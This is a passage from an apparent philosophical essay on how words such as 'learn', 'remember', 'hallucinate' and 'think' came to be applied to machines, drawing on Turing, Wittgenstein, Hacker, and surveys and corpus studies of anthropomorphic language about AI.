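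The noun "computer" fails all three tests. If someone was a computer in 1940, one could infer that she had an employer, but that inference doesn't carry over to a laptop. "The laboratory has six computers, two of them married" sounds like a joke. Anyone who mentions her computer and is asked whether it hopes for promotion will explain that she meant the machine. The verb "compute" behaves differently. Before John Glenn orbited the Earth in 1962, the NASA mathematician Katherine Johnson checked by hand the figures that an electronic computer had produced for his flight. "Johnson and the machine computed the same trajectory" contains no pun, and both sets of figures could be right or wrong. Bennett and Hacker would still deny that the machine literally calculated anything, but few other speakers would withdraw the sentence. So "computer" acquired a new sense when people began using it for a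 device instead of an occupation, but "compute" may have kept its old sense and simply come to apply to machines as well.

Nyiri quotes a 1931 notebook entry in which Wittgenstein asks why we can't imagine a machine with memory. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, had called the part that held numbers the "store". In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann used "memory" in his report on the design of an electronic computer and compared the computer's parts to nerve cells. Turing preferred "store" in 1950 and compared it mainly to the paper a human computer writes on.

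Computer memory is measured in gigabytes, and a customer can buy more and plug it in. "My grandmother has less memory than my phone" is a joke because it treats this and human memory as the same thing. If asked whether her phone remembers the holiday in its photographs, an owner will say that it only stores them. "Memory" has a new sense here, and Bennett and Hacker's comparison with a filing cabinet fits it well. The comparison fits less well when an AI agent keeps notes about its user and consults them later. "Both the agent and his sister remembered that Sam doesn't eat fish" sounds normal. It supports the usual inference that both will avoid booking a fish restaurant, but not that the agent can recall the evening when Sam told it. "Remember" in a sentence like this is therefore still close to its old use, even though the computing sense of "memory" is not.

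"Hallucinate" came into English in the seventeenth century from a Latin verb for wandering in one's mind, and some early writers used it to mean simply being mistaken. Doctors later restricted it to seeming to perceive what isn't there. In 2000 the computer scientists Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade used "hallucinating" for a program that added plausible detail to blurred pictures of faces, which they considered useful. Researchers later applied the word to invented statements in machine-written text. *Cambridge Dictionary* made "hallucinate" its word of the year for 2023, with a new definition under which an artificial intelligence hallucinates when it produces false information.

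"Hallucinate" has a new sense when applied to chatbots. A patient who hallucinates a spider on the wall seems to see one, but when people say that a chatbot hallucinated a court case, they mean only that it made the case up. The two senses are different enough that "The patient and the chatbot both hallucinated last night" is a pun. The dictionary's new definition of "hallucinate" is therefore not evidence that people now credit machines with experiences.

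### Learning

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, made the term "machine learning" well known in 1959 with a paper on a program that improved at draughts. He wrote cautiously that the program behaved in a way that in people or animals "would be described as involving the process of learning", but engineers now say without qualification that programs learn.

Vázquez Hernández uses conceptual analysis to examine whether they are still using the old concept. He describes a child whose teacher shows her the primary colours, and people who teach themselves, such as the composer Arnold Schoenberg, who began writing for the violin at nine without supervision. He then builds two simple programs. One uses "supervised learning" to fit a line to pairs of numbers and predict new ones from it. The other uses "unsupervised learning" to sort data into groups without any examples of correct answers.

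He compares the four cases on nineteen features. The colour lesson shares training, testing, examples and an authority figure with supervised learning, but has much less in common with unsupervised learning. No feature definitely belongs to all four, though memory comes close. Both human cases involve understanding and acquiring an ability, which he treats as independent of what the programs do. He concludes that "learning" is one family-resemblance concept that extends across people and machines.

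The result depends heavily on Vázquez Hernández's choice of features. A list that included growth, curiosity and forgetting would have put the programs further from the child. He also says that the engineers' use is secondary to the ordinary one, differs from it in meaning and marks a change in grammar. This is compatible with his claim that there is "one concept", since a branch of a family can have its own rules, but it means that the claim doesn't answer the dilemma. Someone who denies that machines learn in the ordinary sense can accept the whole comparison. Vázquez Hernández even supports that position when he insists that people who say a machine learns are not ascribing a mind to it.

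His best evidence is a change in how people use the sentence "The machine cannot learn." He suggests that it may once have expressed a rule. An engineer can now use it to report that a program has failed to find the pattern in some data, and a colleague can show that she is wrong.

"Learn" also does well on the tests. "The toddler, the puppy and the program all learned to tell cats from dogs" isn't a pun. In all three cases we can infer that the learner will do better with new animals than it did before, and that it may have picked up on the wrong feature, such as the collar. If someone asks whether the program really learned this, an engineer will probably show the results rather than withdraw the claim. It helps that psychologists had long spoken of learning in rats, which can't say what they have learned either. "Learn" seems to have been extended to machines more smoothly than any other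 word considered here, perhaps because it had already been extended so far.

### Thinking

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model it described as spending more time thinking before it responds. In February 2025 Anthropic added an "extended thinking" mode to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and let customers set a thinking budget in tokens, the pieces of words a model reads and writes. In this use, "thinking" is a label for the text a model writes before its answer.

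Some of the usual inferences carry over to the new use. If a colleague thinks for a minute before replying, we expect a better reply, and the same usually holds for a model. We may also expect false starts and corrections. But a model's text counts as thinking because of where it comes in the output, not what it contains. A model that repeated one word a thousand times there would still use up its thinking budget, though a person who did the same before answering wouldn't have thought about the question.

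The other tests give mixed results. "Maria and the model both thought for a minute before answering" is hardly a pun, but "Maria has 8,000 tokens of thinking left" is. A developer pressed by a critic may retreat to the technical definition, as LaCroix and colleagues complain. A user who says the agent spent ages thinking about the wrong folder may not retreat, because she can point to the passage where it did so. The label seems to have a technical sense that people easily confuse with the ordinary one because the two overlap.

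"The agent thinks that the March file is missing" uses "think" differently, and would make sense even if the agent wrote no extra text. We can infer from it that the agent won't try to open the file, that it will look elsewhere if it needs the figures, and that someone can correct it. We can also say "Maria and the agent both think the file is missing, but it's in the archive" without punning, and a colleague would understand that both are wrong. If the colleague asks whether the agent really thinks so, some speakers will say that it's only a way of talking, and others will point to what the agent did. On these tests, this use of "think" is much closer to "learn" than to "hallucinate", although it supports no inference about worry or surprise.

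### Does science extend ordinary concepts or reject them?

Trigg and Kalish oppose the idea that scientific uses of psychological words generally grow out of ordinary ones. To the claim that cognitive scientists only make our rough everyday notions more precise, they reply that scientists who offer theories of what thinking is are "rejecting" our ordinary understanding of ourselves "wholesale". They are writing about theories of mind and brain, not about machines.

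1. Suppose that persons are essentially things that can think.
2. Suppose also that thinking is information processing.
3. Brains process information, so brains can think.
4. Persons might therefore be brains.
5. But persons, as we ordinarily conceive them, can make promises, marry and break the law, and a brain is a bodily organ, which need not be able to do anything of the kind.
6. So a theory that leads to step 4 doesn't refine our ordinary concept of a person. It conflicts with it.

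Trigg and Kalish recommend that cognitive scientists look for what makes thinking possible and stop trying to say what thinking is. A fire can't burn without oxygen, but oxygen isn't part of what a fire is. In the same way, certain computations in the brain may be necessary for a person to judge that the file is missing without being the judgement itself. If they are right, an engineer who found the same computations in a machine wouldn't have shown that the machine judges anything.

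Trigg and Kalish's argument is strong against anyone who simply defines thinking as information processing, a definition under which thermostats think. Such a definition gives the word a new meaning, much as Chomsky's "cognize" borrowed the standing of "know". The argument is weaker as a general claim about science. People who learned that whales aren't fish gave up a firm belief about whales but kept the concept of a whale. To show that a theory replaces a concept, Trigg and Kalish need to show that it conflicts with something essential to the concept, not just with something people believed. The ability to make promises may well be essential to being a person, but a toddler who looks for the cat under the sofa can think without it.

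The argument also doesn't apply to a user who sees the agent look in three folders and then restore a backup, and says it thinks the file is missing. She has no theory of thinking. She is using the same sort of evidence she uses with people, and whether her remark is justified depends on that evidence.

### What a change in usage can overturn

The objection from change attacks premise 6, the claim that only the present rules ever bear on whether machines can think. The objection fails wherever the word has been given a different meaning. If "think" changes as "hallucinate" did, people in 2050 will say truly that machines think, and Hacker's denial will be as safe from refutation as the zoologist's statement about mice. This also limits what reformers can achieve. In *Conceptual control*, Fischer (2020) distinguishes conceptual engineers who want to replace existing concepts from those who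 want only to improve them. But as he describes them, even the second group try to give an established word a new meaning or sense. If they succeed, they may have improved the word, but they won't have refuted anyone who used it in its old sense.

The objection also doesn't cover machines that come to satisfy unchanged rules for using "think". Such a machine would be a counterexample to premise 4, the premise that no machine behaves as the rules require.

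The objection succeeds where the old rules left a case open and people settle it while continuing to use the word much as before, as they did with "mother" and seem to have done with "learn". The later use then belongs to the same concept, even though the earlier rules didn't determine it. Anyone who said in advance that those rules excluded it was wrong. "Thinks that the file is missing" may now be such a case, because the agent meets so many of the ordinary criteria but lacks a body and a childhood, and nobody had to decide before how much those matter.

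A defender of the present-usage view can still insist on the old restriction, whatever machines do and however people come to talk. Waismann discussed a similar policy about length. We assume that if rod *a* is as long as rod *b*, and *b* is as long as *c*, then *a* is as long as *c*. Suppose rods began to violate this rule whenever anyone laid them side by side. Someone could keep the rule by blaming a distorting force every time, and no measurement would refute him. But the rule would no longer help anyone predict whether a shelf will fit an alcove. A defender can protect "Machines cannot think" from refutation in the same way, but the claim would then give an office manager no reason to expect the agent to fail to find the file.

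## How far talk about machines has changed since 1950

In 1950 Turing made two forecasts about the end of the century, both offered as conjectures. He thought that after five minutes of questions an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling a well-programmed computer from a person. Machines reached that standard about a quarter of a century late. He also believed that "the use of words and general educated opinion" would change so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

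The forecast about people is testable, but it covers both opinion and usage, which can differ. Opinion is what people answer when asked whether machines can think, and usage is what they say and write when nobody has asked. An office worker in 1999 could say "Hang on, it's thinking" while her computer showed an hourglass, and probably nobody would have contradicted her. If a colleague had asked whether she believed the computer had thoughts, she might well have said no.

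Turing also had a theory about why people in 1950 denied that machines could do what thinkers do. He wrote that everyone had seen thousands of machines, which were ugly, did one narrow job each and were useless for anything slightly different. People concluded that all machines must be like that, much as most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. If he was right, people were generalising hastily and would change their minds as they met better machines.

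### What people say when someone asks them

Some people connected computers with thinking well before the end of the century. Robert Lee surveyed Americans about computers in 1963 and published his analysis in 1970. *A survey of attitudes toward computers*, an article about Australians roughly a decade later, sums up the North American result: people saw computers either as "beneficial tools of mankind" or as "awesome thinking machines". These labels for broad attitudes suggest that the idea of a thinking computer was already familiar when computers filled whole rooms and most people had never used one, but they don't show how many people would have said outright that a computer thinks.

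Some time before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Livengood and Sytsma asked one group of native English speakers "Could a machine think?", a second group the same question about a computer, and a third group about a robot. Everyone had to answer yes or no. Of the 65 people asked about a machine, 17 said yes (26 per cent), compared with 27 of the 75 asked about a computer (36 per cent) and 27 of the 56 asked about a robot (48 per cent).

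They then asked the participants whether computers, or robots, are machines. All but two of 140 people agreed that computers are, and all 56 agreed that robots are. Anyone who thinks that a robot could think, and that robots are machines, is committed to saying that a machine could think. Yet the share of people who said yes was 22 percentage points higher for "robot" than for "machine". Each person answered only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but if the groups were otherwise alike, about one person in five would have answered differently if asked about the other noun. Livengood and Sytsma suspect a fairly superficial cause, which is that people now tend to say "computer" or "robot", not "machine", when they talk about intelligence. The word "machine" may make people think of something like a lathe instead.

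With samples this small, only the gap between "machine" and "robot" is hard to explain by chance, and its true size could be anywhere from about 5 to about 39 points. The participants were volunteers who took the survey through a single website. Most were American, and they were not a representative sample of any country.

Livengood and Sytsma looked for traces of the change Turing expected among the 65 people who heard "machine". If opinion had been shifting from one generation to the next, older people should have been less likely to say yes, but the correlation between age and saying yes was close to zero (0.04). Ten of the 29 people with at least some college education said yes, compared with 7 of the other 36. This fits Turing's phrase about educated opinion, but a difference that big turns up by chance fairly often in groups of this size. Answers differed more by religion, as 15 of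 the 36 people who took little or no part in organised religion said yes, compared with 2 of the other 29.

Several participants reasoned that a machine cannot think because it has no brain, while a few thought that computers do have brains and so perhaps can think. Others said that thinking requires feelings, consciousness, free will or being alive. One person had seen so many supposedly impossible things happen that they wouldn't rule out thinking machines, which is almost exactly the change of mind that Turing's theory predicts.

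On this evidence, Turing's forecast about opinion failed. About three in four of these people would have disagreed with someone who said that a machine could think, and about half with someone who said that a robot could. They were also asked only whether a machine *could* think, and presumably fewer would have said that any machine already did. But the figures are now dated, because the participants had never talked to anything like the chatbots and agents of 2026. Livengood and Sytsma also asked each group only once, so their results can't show which way opinion was moving. That would require asking similar people the same question at different dates.

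Sytsma and others had earlier described a simple robot to people and asked whether it had particular mental states. People were generally willing to say that it could see but not that it felt pain, at least when it had a hard metal body. They were mildly willing to say it felt pain when its "hands" were soft and fleshy. Livengood and Sytsma infer that people treat pain as something in a part of the body, and that their doubt is therefore less about whether the robot has a mind than about whether pain can occur in metal. Their judgements about pain thus depended on whether the robot's parts were soft or hard, the difference that Putnam thought it silly to go by.

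### Mental verbs in the news

Surveys have a drawback as evidence of usage, because they make people stop and consider the word. Jeanine Aune, Matthew Baker, Jo Mackiewicz and colleagues avoided this in *Anthropomorphizing Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by searching more than 20 billion words of news writing for mental verbs used with "AI" or "ChatGPT". They found that journalists seldom used the two together.

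In many of the pairings the researchers did find, the verb did not have a mental sense. According to News From The States, the results surprised them, and even a verb such as "learns" did not always imply, in context, that the program was like a person. A journalist who writes that a hospital's AI learns from old X-rays may mean only that engineers use the X-rays to adjust it. That doesn't make "learns" a figure of speech, just as it isn't one when psychologists say that rats learn.

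To judge whether journalists "seldom" use mental verbs with "AI" and "ChatGPT", it would also help to know how often they use them with "the government" or "the market". Nearly every phrase is rare in 20 billion words, and most news about AI is about companies, laws and jobs, so the sentences often don't describe the AI doing anything. A search for "AI" and "ChatGPT" also misses "the chatbot", "it" and the names of other products, and some journalists may have been following house rules about how to describe AI.

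Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage from the six months before ChatGPT's release with coverage from the six months after it. They collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites in the United States, Britain and India, and used a computer program to label the roles in about 49,000 sentences. In "AI says the painting is a fake", for example, AI has the role of speaker. They listed roles that people normally fill, such as speaking, knowing, deciding and feeling, and counted the sentences that gave one of them to AI.

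The proportion of such sentences fell after ChatGPT's release, from 3.22 per cent (190 sentences) to 2.33 per cent (1,011 sentences). The rate rose for some roles and fell for others. The table gives approximate rates, calculated from the counts.

| Role given to AI | Per 10,000 sentences about AI, before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coming to believe something | 47 | 14 |
| Holding an opinion | 27 | 7 |
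| Being aware of something | 59 | 31 |
| Understanding something | 12 | 12 |
| Making a statement | 20 | 27 |
| Replying to someone | 15 | 34 |
| Feeling an emotion (four roles together) | 10 | 10 |

The falls for believing, having opinions and being aware are too large to be due to chance. The rises for making statements and replying could be due to chance, because the earlier period had only about twenty such sentences.

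One kind of news article explains much of the overall fall. In the summer of 2022, several companies released programs that make pictures from descriptions, and news sites published many articles showing what AI "thinks" some celebrity will look like at 50 or 70. Two people read the 190 earlier sentences, and one put 42 in this group and the other 48. In a sample of 200 later sentences, they found 11 and 17. Without these sentences, the proportion falls only from about 2.5 per cent to about 2.2, so roughly two-thirds of the fall disappears. The journalists were using "thinks" much as people do when they say that a badly placed thermometer thinks it's summer, and were hardly crediting a picture program with an opinion about ageing.

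Although the proportion of human-like descriptions fell, their number rose greatly, as the news sites went from about 132 articles a month to about 842. Ryazanov and colleagues point out that someone who read only about AI became less likely to come across such a description in any given sentence, while someone who read the news in general met far more of them. The rise in number may matter more for the future of a word than the fall in proportion, because people pick up a way of talking by hearing it often.

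The two readers agreed on only 65 per cent of the earlier sentences and 59.5 per cent of the later ones. The reader trained in computer science was more likely than the one trained in social science to find nothing human-like in a sentence, or only an established technical term. They may have understood the same words differently, since someone who has worked with "machine learning" for years may read "learning" as just the name of a procedure.

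### Researchers' own prose

Researchers have changed their own language more clearly than journalists have. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, measured this without a list of mental words. They took sentences about an algorithm, model, system or something similar and blanked out the word for it, which gives, for instance, "The ___ struggles with long sentences." They then had a language model estimate how likely various pronouns were to fill the gap. The score for a sentence is

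*A* = ln(*P*(human pronouns) / *P*(non-human pronouns)),

where the human pronouns include "he" and "she" and the non-human ones include "it". A score of 0 means that both are equally likely, and a score of 1 means that a human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely. In a random sample of their sentences the average was −3.28, which makes a non-human pronoun about 27 times as likely. So researchers mostly still write about their systems as things.

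The average rose over time, though, in both collections of abstracts that Cheng and colleagues scored. One collection covered about 600,000 papers in computer science and statistics, and the other covered 55,000 in computational linguistics, all from 2007 to 2023. Papers about language models scored higher than others. In the larger collection, part of the rise came from the growing number of machine learning papers, and machine learning was also the only one of the ten biggest fields whose own score rose significantly.

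They also scored almost 14,000 news headlines and opening lines about the papers. These scored as more human-like than the abstracts, but their scores did not rise significantly over the years. Headline writers may have had less room to change because they already used "say", "beat" and "fool", three of the verbs most typical of high-scoring headlines.

A sentence can score high even if its writer doesn't believe that machines think. One high-scoring example, from the news, begins by saying that large language models "don't actually think". The language model predicts a human pronoun there because thinking is a topic associated with humans, and the "don't" makes little difference. A newspaper that published only denials that machines think could therefore get a high score.

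For *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* (2025), Shardlow, Williams and colleagues had three trained students and a senior academic label about 3,600 statements from the abstracts of one computational linguistics conference in 2022, and 756 from 49 news articles published in the early summer of 2023. Wording counted as explicitly human-like if it applied verbs such as "understands", "writes", "says" or "knows" to an AI system. It counted as ambiguous if it used verbs such as "learnt" or "predicted", which an expert would read in a technical sense but a newcomer might not.

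Journalists used explicit wording, with verbs like "knows" and "says", more than twice as often of AI as researchers did. It made up 7.3 per cent of the statements in the news and 2.9 per cent of those in abstracts. Ambiguous wording, with verbs like "learnt", was much more common in both, at 17.2 per cent in the news and 19.8 per cent in abstracts.

Shardlow and colleagues then trained a program on the labelled abstracts and ran it on nearly 45,000 others, going back to 1991. The predicted level of human-like wording rose at every conference they examined. The program's predictions are rough, and in testing they accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the labels. It was also trained only on abstracts from 2022, so its predictions for the 1990s call for particular caution. But Cheng and colleagues found a rise in largely the same archive using a different method, and the two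 methods are unlikely to have erred in the same direction.

The cause of the rise is less clear. A typical program of the early 1990s might have marked the nouns and verbs in a sentence. By 2023, many papers were about programs that hold conversations. A researcher who writes that a chatbot "answers" questions may be using the word as a researcher in 1991 would have, if there had been such a chatbot to describe.

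### What people compare AI with

The largest change is in what the public compares AI with. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked about a thousand Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___". They collected nearly 12,000 usable answers over twelve months of surveying between May 2023 and August 2024. The most common comparisons were with a tool, such as a calculator or Swiss Army knife, and a brain (about 10 per cent each), followed by a search engine (9 per cent).

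The proportion of human-like comparisons rose by 34 per cent over the period, relative to its starting level. More people compared AI with a teacher, a friend or an assistant as the months went by, and fewer with a computer or a search engine. Comparisons with a brain showed no clear trend.

People's comparisons also became warmer, while the competence they implied fell by about 8 per cent. Turing's theory implies that people come to see machines as more like themselves because the machines impress them, but these Americans came to see AI as more like a person and, if anything, as slightly less capable. Perhaps many of them had begun to chat with it and felt friendly towards it despite its mistakes. This is a guess, since the survey wasn't designed to find out why the comparisons changed.

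Older Americans were more likely than younger ones to make human-like comparisons, and women and people of colour were also more likely to make them. If the change Turing predicted were happening because young people grow up with new habits of speech, one would expect younger Americans to be the more likely group.

The researchers had asked for comparisons, and a person who calls AI a wise old friend needn't believe that it thinks. The scoring method also favours comparisons to people over comparisons to minds. Cheng and colleagues used the pronoun score again, so "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher". "AI is a brain" would probably not count, although brains are closely tied to thinking. One participant compared AI to a robot "that tries to think" but "has no feelings".

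### Why the results differ

Most of the apparent disagreement among these researchers comes from how each team counted. Their results differ on whether mental verbs are rare in the news or appear in nearly half of all news articles, and on whether human-like language is rising, falling or staying the same.

Studies of how people talk about machines would have treated the sentence "The AI learns from its users" differently. Aune and colleagues would have identified "learns" as a mental verb, but might then have decided from the context that it wasn't used in a mental sense. Shardlow and colleagues would have called the sentence ambiguous. Ryazanov and colleagues would have counted it, because their program treats a learner as someone who becomes aware of something. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues would have skipped it because "AI" wasn't on their main list of words for technical systems, even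 though "learn" is one of the verbs most typical of sentences with a high pronoun score in research papers. When Shardlow and colleagues compared that pronoun score with their own labels, the correlation was only 0.19, which means the two measures barely track the same thing.

How common human-like descriptions of machines seem depends on whether one counts statements or articles. In the articles that Shardlow and colleagues labelled, only 7.3 per cent of statements were explicitly human-like, but 46.9 per cent of the articles contained at least one such statement.

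The studies also cover different writers and periods. A researcher describing a system to colleagues, a journalist trying to attract clicks and a member of the public filling in a blank have different reasons for choosing a word, so a trend among researchers needn't appear in headlines. The comparison that starts in the summer of 2022 begins during a craze for AI portraits, which made the language used in the months after ChatGPT's release look restrained by comparison. The survey of metaphors began in May 2023, when that craze was over and millions of people were trying out chatbots.

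Results for the same people and the same sort of wording agree quite well. Two methods show that research abstracts became more human-like in their wording over the decades, and two show that news writing was more human-like than research writing. The evidence on whether news writing has itself become more human-like is weak, and it points to no change or a small fall in the rate.

### Whether the wording changes readers' minds

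Critics of describing AI in human terms often say it misleads the public. If they are right, such language might also become more common, as people who read that AI "thinks" come to believe it and repeat it. Aune and colleagues recommended research on whether even infrequent use has "an outsized effect" on how people think about AI, according to SciTechDaily.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on 815 Americans between January and May 2026. Most of them read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Half of these readers got human-like wording, and the other half got the same content in plain wording. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while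 the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A separate group of 97 read articles about the dangers of AI. Before and after reading, everyone answered questions such as who is to blame when AI does harm and whether it will replace doctors and teachers.

The human-like wording made little or no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the two topics, the evidence favoured no effect over an effect on 12 of their 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other, which concerned how AI will compare with human teachers. The articles about danger, by contrast, made readers markedly more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make it safe. So a single reading session can change people's views, but the articles' content mattered much more than whether they said that AI "thinks".

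Participants also described a conversation between a person and a chatbot, before and after reading. Those who had read human-like wording about language models did not use more of it themselves than those who had read the plain version. There was some evidence that people who had read about the dangers used more of it. Perhaps people more readily describe something as an agent after reading that it is dangerous.

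Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment, a single reading session, can't show the effects of years of exposure, and a way of talking normally takes years to spread. They also didn't ask readers whether AI thinks. Readers may have taken "think" literally or figuratively, or hardly noticed it, and in each case their opinions about doctors and blame could have stayed the same.

### Which words have moved

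The use of "says" has changed the most. Two people sorted sentences for Ryazanov and colleagues, and both found many more about AI communicating after ChatGPT than before it (40 against 11 by one reader's count and 53 against 19 by the other's, in samples of similar size). Of the roles journalists most often gave ChatGPT in particular, most involved asking and answering. This is fairly easy to explain, since a chatbot produces sentences in reply to other sentences, and "it said" is the shortest way to report them. People had also long written that a letter or a road sign says something, so applying the verb to chatbots was only a small extension.

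The use of "knows" and "understands" for machines has changed less, or at least less visibly. Journalists use these words of AI more than researchers do. News stories described AI as understanding something at the same rate before and after ChatGPT, but described it as aware of something about half as often afterwards, partly because the celebrity pictures went out of fashion. In computational linguistics, "understand" is typical of the sentences with high pronoun scores, but some of this usage is old, since specialists have called part of their field "natural language understanding" for decades.

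The evidence is unfortunately most mixed for "thinks", the word Turing used. By the summer of 2022 a journalist could write that AI thinks a film star will go grey at 60 and expect nobody to object. In that weak sense Turing's forecast about usage came true, though some twenty years late, or perhaps much earlier if we count the hourglass. But the people who let such headlines pass may have agreed with the majority who told Livengood and Sytsma that a machine could not think, and not objected because they didn't take the remark literally. The forecast would come true in a stronger sense if a speaker could say that a machine thinks, make clear that she meant it literally, and still expect nobody to object. None of these counts of verbs, roles or pronouns was designed to detect that.

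There is little sign that people's use of "feels" for machines has changed. Ryazanov and colleagues' program identified AI as feeling an emotion in about one sentence in a thousand, both before and after ChatGPT. The two human readers disagreed about the direction of change. One found 12 sentences that presented AI as emotional before ChatGPT and 21 after it, while the other found 7 before and 2 after. The rise in warm comparisons isn't evidence of a change either, because people can find an assistant friendly without supposing that it feels anything.

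The only evidence here about "is in pain" comes from the experiments with imaginary robots, in which people were reluctant to say a robot was in pain unless it had soft hands. Those experiments don't track change over time, so they can't show that use of the phrase has stayed the same, but they do suggest what might change it. If people judge pain by the body, a chatbot could become far better at conversation without anyone becoming more willing to say it is in pain. They might say so of a robot that had warm skin and flinched, even if it spoke very little.

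## Whose usage counts, and can counting it reveal a rule?

Researchers who count verbs and survey volunteers are doing something close to what Turing called absurd. In 1950 he wrote that if we find out what "machine" and "think" mean by looking at how people commonly use them, we can hardly avoid concluding that a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll would tell us whether machines can think. "But this is absurd", he wrote, and he turned to his imitation game without explaining why. Livengood and Sytsma find it natural to read the remark as a criticism of Wittgenstein. Turing had attended many of Wittgenstein's 1939 lectures, and in the first of them Wittgenstein said that to understand a phrase is to understand its use. Turing may have thought that something must be wrong with this idea if it turns philosophy into polling.

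### Four reasons for calling it absurd

Livengood and Sytsma consider four reasons Turing might have had for rejecting a poll on whether machines can think. They are most sympathetic to the first, that a poll is unlikely to settle the matter by itself because we probably also need to know what machines can do. From a poll in 1800 on whether a machine could liquefy a gas, we would have learned what people expected of machines but nothing about gases. If this was Turing's reason, the problem is mostly the question he chose, and surveys might still be a good way to find out what its words mean.

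Another possible reason is that polls are too crude. Livengood and Sytsma agree that only asking people "Can machines think?" probably can't reveal how they ordinarily use "think". But they suspect that people who laugh at surveys are judging all surveys by the simplest ones, the same mistake Turing found in people who laughed at the idea of thinking machines. Researchers can also vary the details of a story between groups, time people's answers, test what they misremember later, and search large collections of text.

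Turing might also have feared that polling would make philosophy too easy. Livengood and Sytsma recall the professor in *Gulliver's Travels* whose method lets the most ignorant person write books of philosophy with a little physical effort. They reply that good surveys are hard to do, and that a few advances by survey would not make the rest of philosophy easy. They connect this fear with the 1939 lectures, where Wittgenstein said that Turing suspected him of "introducing Bolshevism into mathematics". On their reading, Turing worried in both cases that popular assent would replace expert training.

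The last reason is that relying on a poll seems to mean assuming that ordinary speakers are never wrong. Livengood and Sytsma reply that they can be wrong in two ways. A speaker may talk all week in a way that allows for thinking machines and then tell a pollster that there could be no such thing. Or she may misuse words, like Constable Dogberry in *Much Ado About Nothing*, who says that the watch have "comprehended two auspicious persons". Dogberry is wrong because he means to speak the same language as his neighbours, who would say "apprehended" and "suspicious", and he would not be wrong if the whole town had always talked as he does.

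### Asking people and studying their words

Livengood and Sytsma distinguish asking people whether machines can think from studying how they use "machine" and "think". A person's answer to the question doesn't reveal the reason for it. Someone who says no may be drawing a correct conclusion from her concepts, or she may be generalising hastily from toasters and lawnmowers. Researchers who study the words try to find out what she means by each before asking what she ought to say about machines.

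For example, researchers could tell several groups about the agent and the March figures, changing one detail for each group. They could vary whether the agent searches other folders or stops at the first, and whether the storyteller calls it a robot or a program. If people are much more likely to say that the agent thinks the file is missing when it searches, then searching is probably one of their criteria for thinking. If the word "robot" makes as much difference, as it seemed to in Livengood and Sytsma's survey, then some of the answers depend on the label rather than on what the agent does.

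Even a perfect study of this kind might not settle whether machines can think. Livengood and Sytsma imagine several results. People might turn out to believe that nothing with a soul is a machine and that nothing without a soul can think. It would follow that no machine can think, whatever engineers built. Or people might count anything that calculates as a machine and regard thinking as calculating. Everything that thinks would then be a machine. Or they might count anything a person could assemble from levers, wheels, screws and other simple parts as a machine, and say that anything thinks if it can represent its surroundings, draw conclusions, choose actions and revise its methods when they fail. Their concepts would then leave the answer open until someone built a machine that could do these things or proved that nobody could. This last result is closest to Wittgenstein's phrase "behaves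 like".

### Laws, manners and donkeys

Hacker thinks that philosophers can do without such studies. He compares describing the use of a word to describing the laws of the land. A lawyer can tell you the speed limit without timing cars, and drivers who exceed it are breaking the law even if most drivers do it. By the same reasoning, a common mistake in using a word is still a mistake. Hacker adds that a chess master can state the rules of chess without consulting other players. Competent speakers likewise know the rules for their words, although they may find them hard to describe. For example, most people use "nearly" and "almost" correctly but can't say how they differ.

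The comparison with law and chess works less well when people disagree. Chess players who disagree about a move can look up the rule, and lawyers can read the statute. No written rule settles how to use "think", and dictionary editors base their entries on what people say and write. Hacker also mentions describing the mores of a society, which is a closer comparison but supports him less because mores change. A man who kept his hat on at dinner in 1900 was being rude. If nearly everyone now does so and nobody minds, it is no longer rude, and a writer on manners who hadn't checked recent practice would get this wrong.

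Philosophers argued about this in the 1950s, as Hansen recounts in *Must We Measure What We Mean?* The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished the use of a word, which is a technique that people can get wrong, from usage, which is only a custom. He thought it philosophically pointless to ask how common a usage was. He also claimed that people ordinarily discuss whether an action was voluntary only when it seems to have been somebody's fault. Benson Mates, a logician at Berkeley, asked how Ryle knew. Ryle's colleague J. L. Austin had written of making a gift "voluntarily", which is nobody's fault. If Oxford professors couldn't agree, Mates said, a larger sample was unlikely to do better. (Hansen points out that Ryle was discussing the adjective and Austin the adverb, so they didn't strictly contradict each other.)

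Austin's examples show how much a philosopher can learn without a survey, and also what can go wrong. Suppose you dislike your donkey and decide to shoot it. If you shoot the donkey you think is yours and find that it was your neighbour's, you shot it by mistake. If you aim at your own donkey but the animals move as you fire, and you hit your neighbour's, you shot it by accident. Readers tend to agree, and many learn something about two expressions they have used all their lives.

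Austin was less successful with his example of a man who is hurrying to stop a riot and drives over a child's go-cart in his way. Austin said the man did this deliberately but not intentionally, because running over the go-cart was never part of his plan. Hansen and Emmanuel Chemla gave some people the story with Austin's explanation, some the story with an explanation favouring the opposite verdict, and some the story alone. Reversing the explanation easily reversed people's judgements, and those who read no explanation had no preference. So a philosopher who reports what "we" would say may have persuaded us to say it. Bennett and Hacker's comparison of computers to filing cabinets could have the same effect. Researchers could check by showing half the participants a filing cabinet and the other half an agent that consults its notes, then asking everyone whether computers remember things.

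People can also be wrong about how they speak. The linguist William Labov interviewed a New York mother and daughter who ridiculed a speaker for dropping an *r* and insisted that they never did so. They were disheartened when he played back part of the interview, in which they regularly dropped theirs. Hacker could reply that pronunciation has nothing to do with sense. But according to Hansen, experts and ordinary speakers largely agree about whether a sentence sounds acceptable, whereas people differ more about what names and words for natural kinds refer to. A dispute about what "think" applies to is more like a disagreement about what a word refers to.

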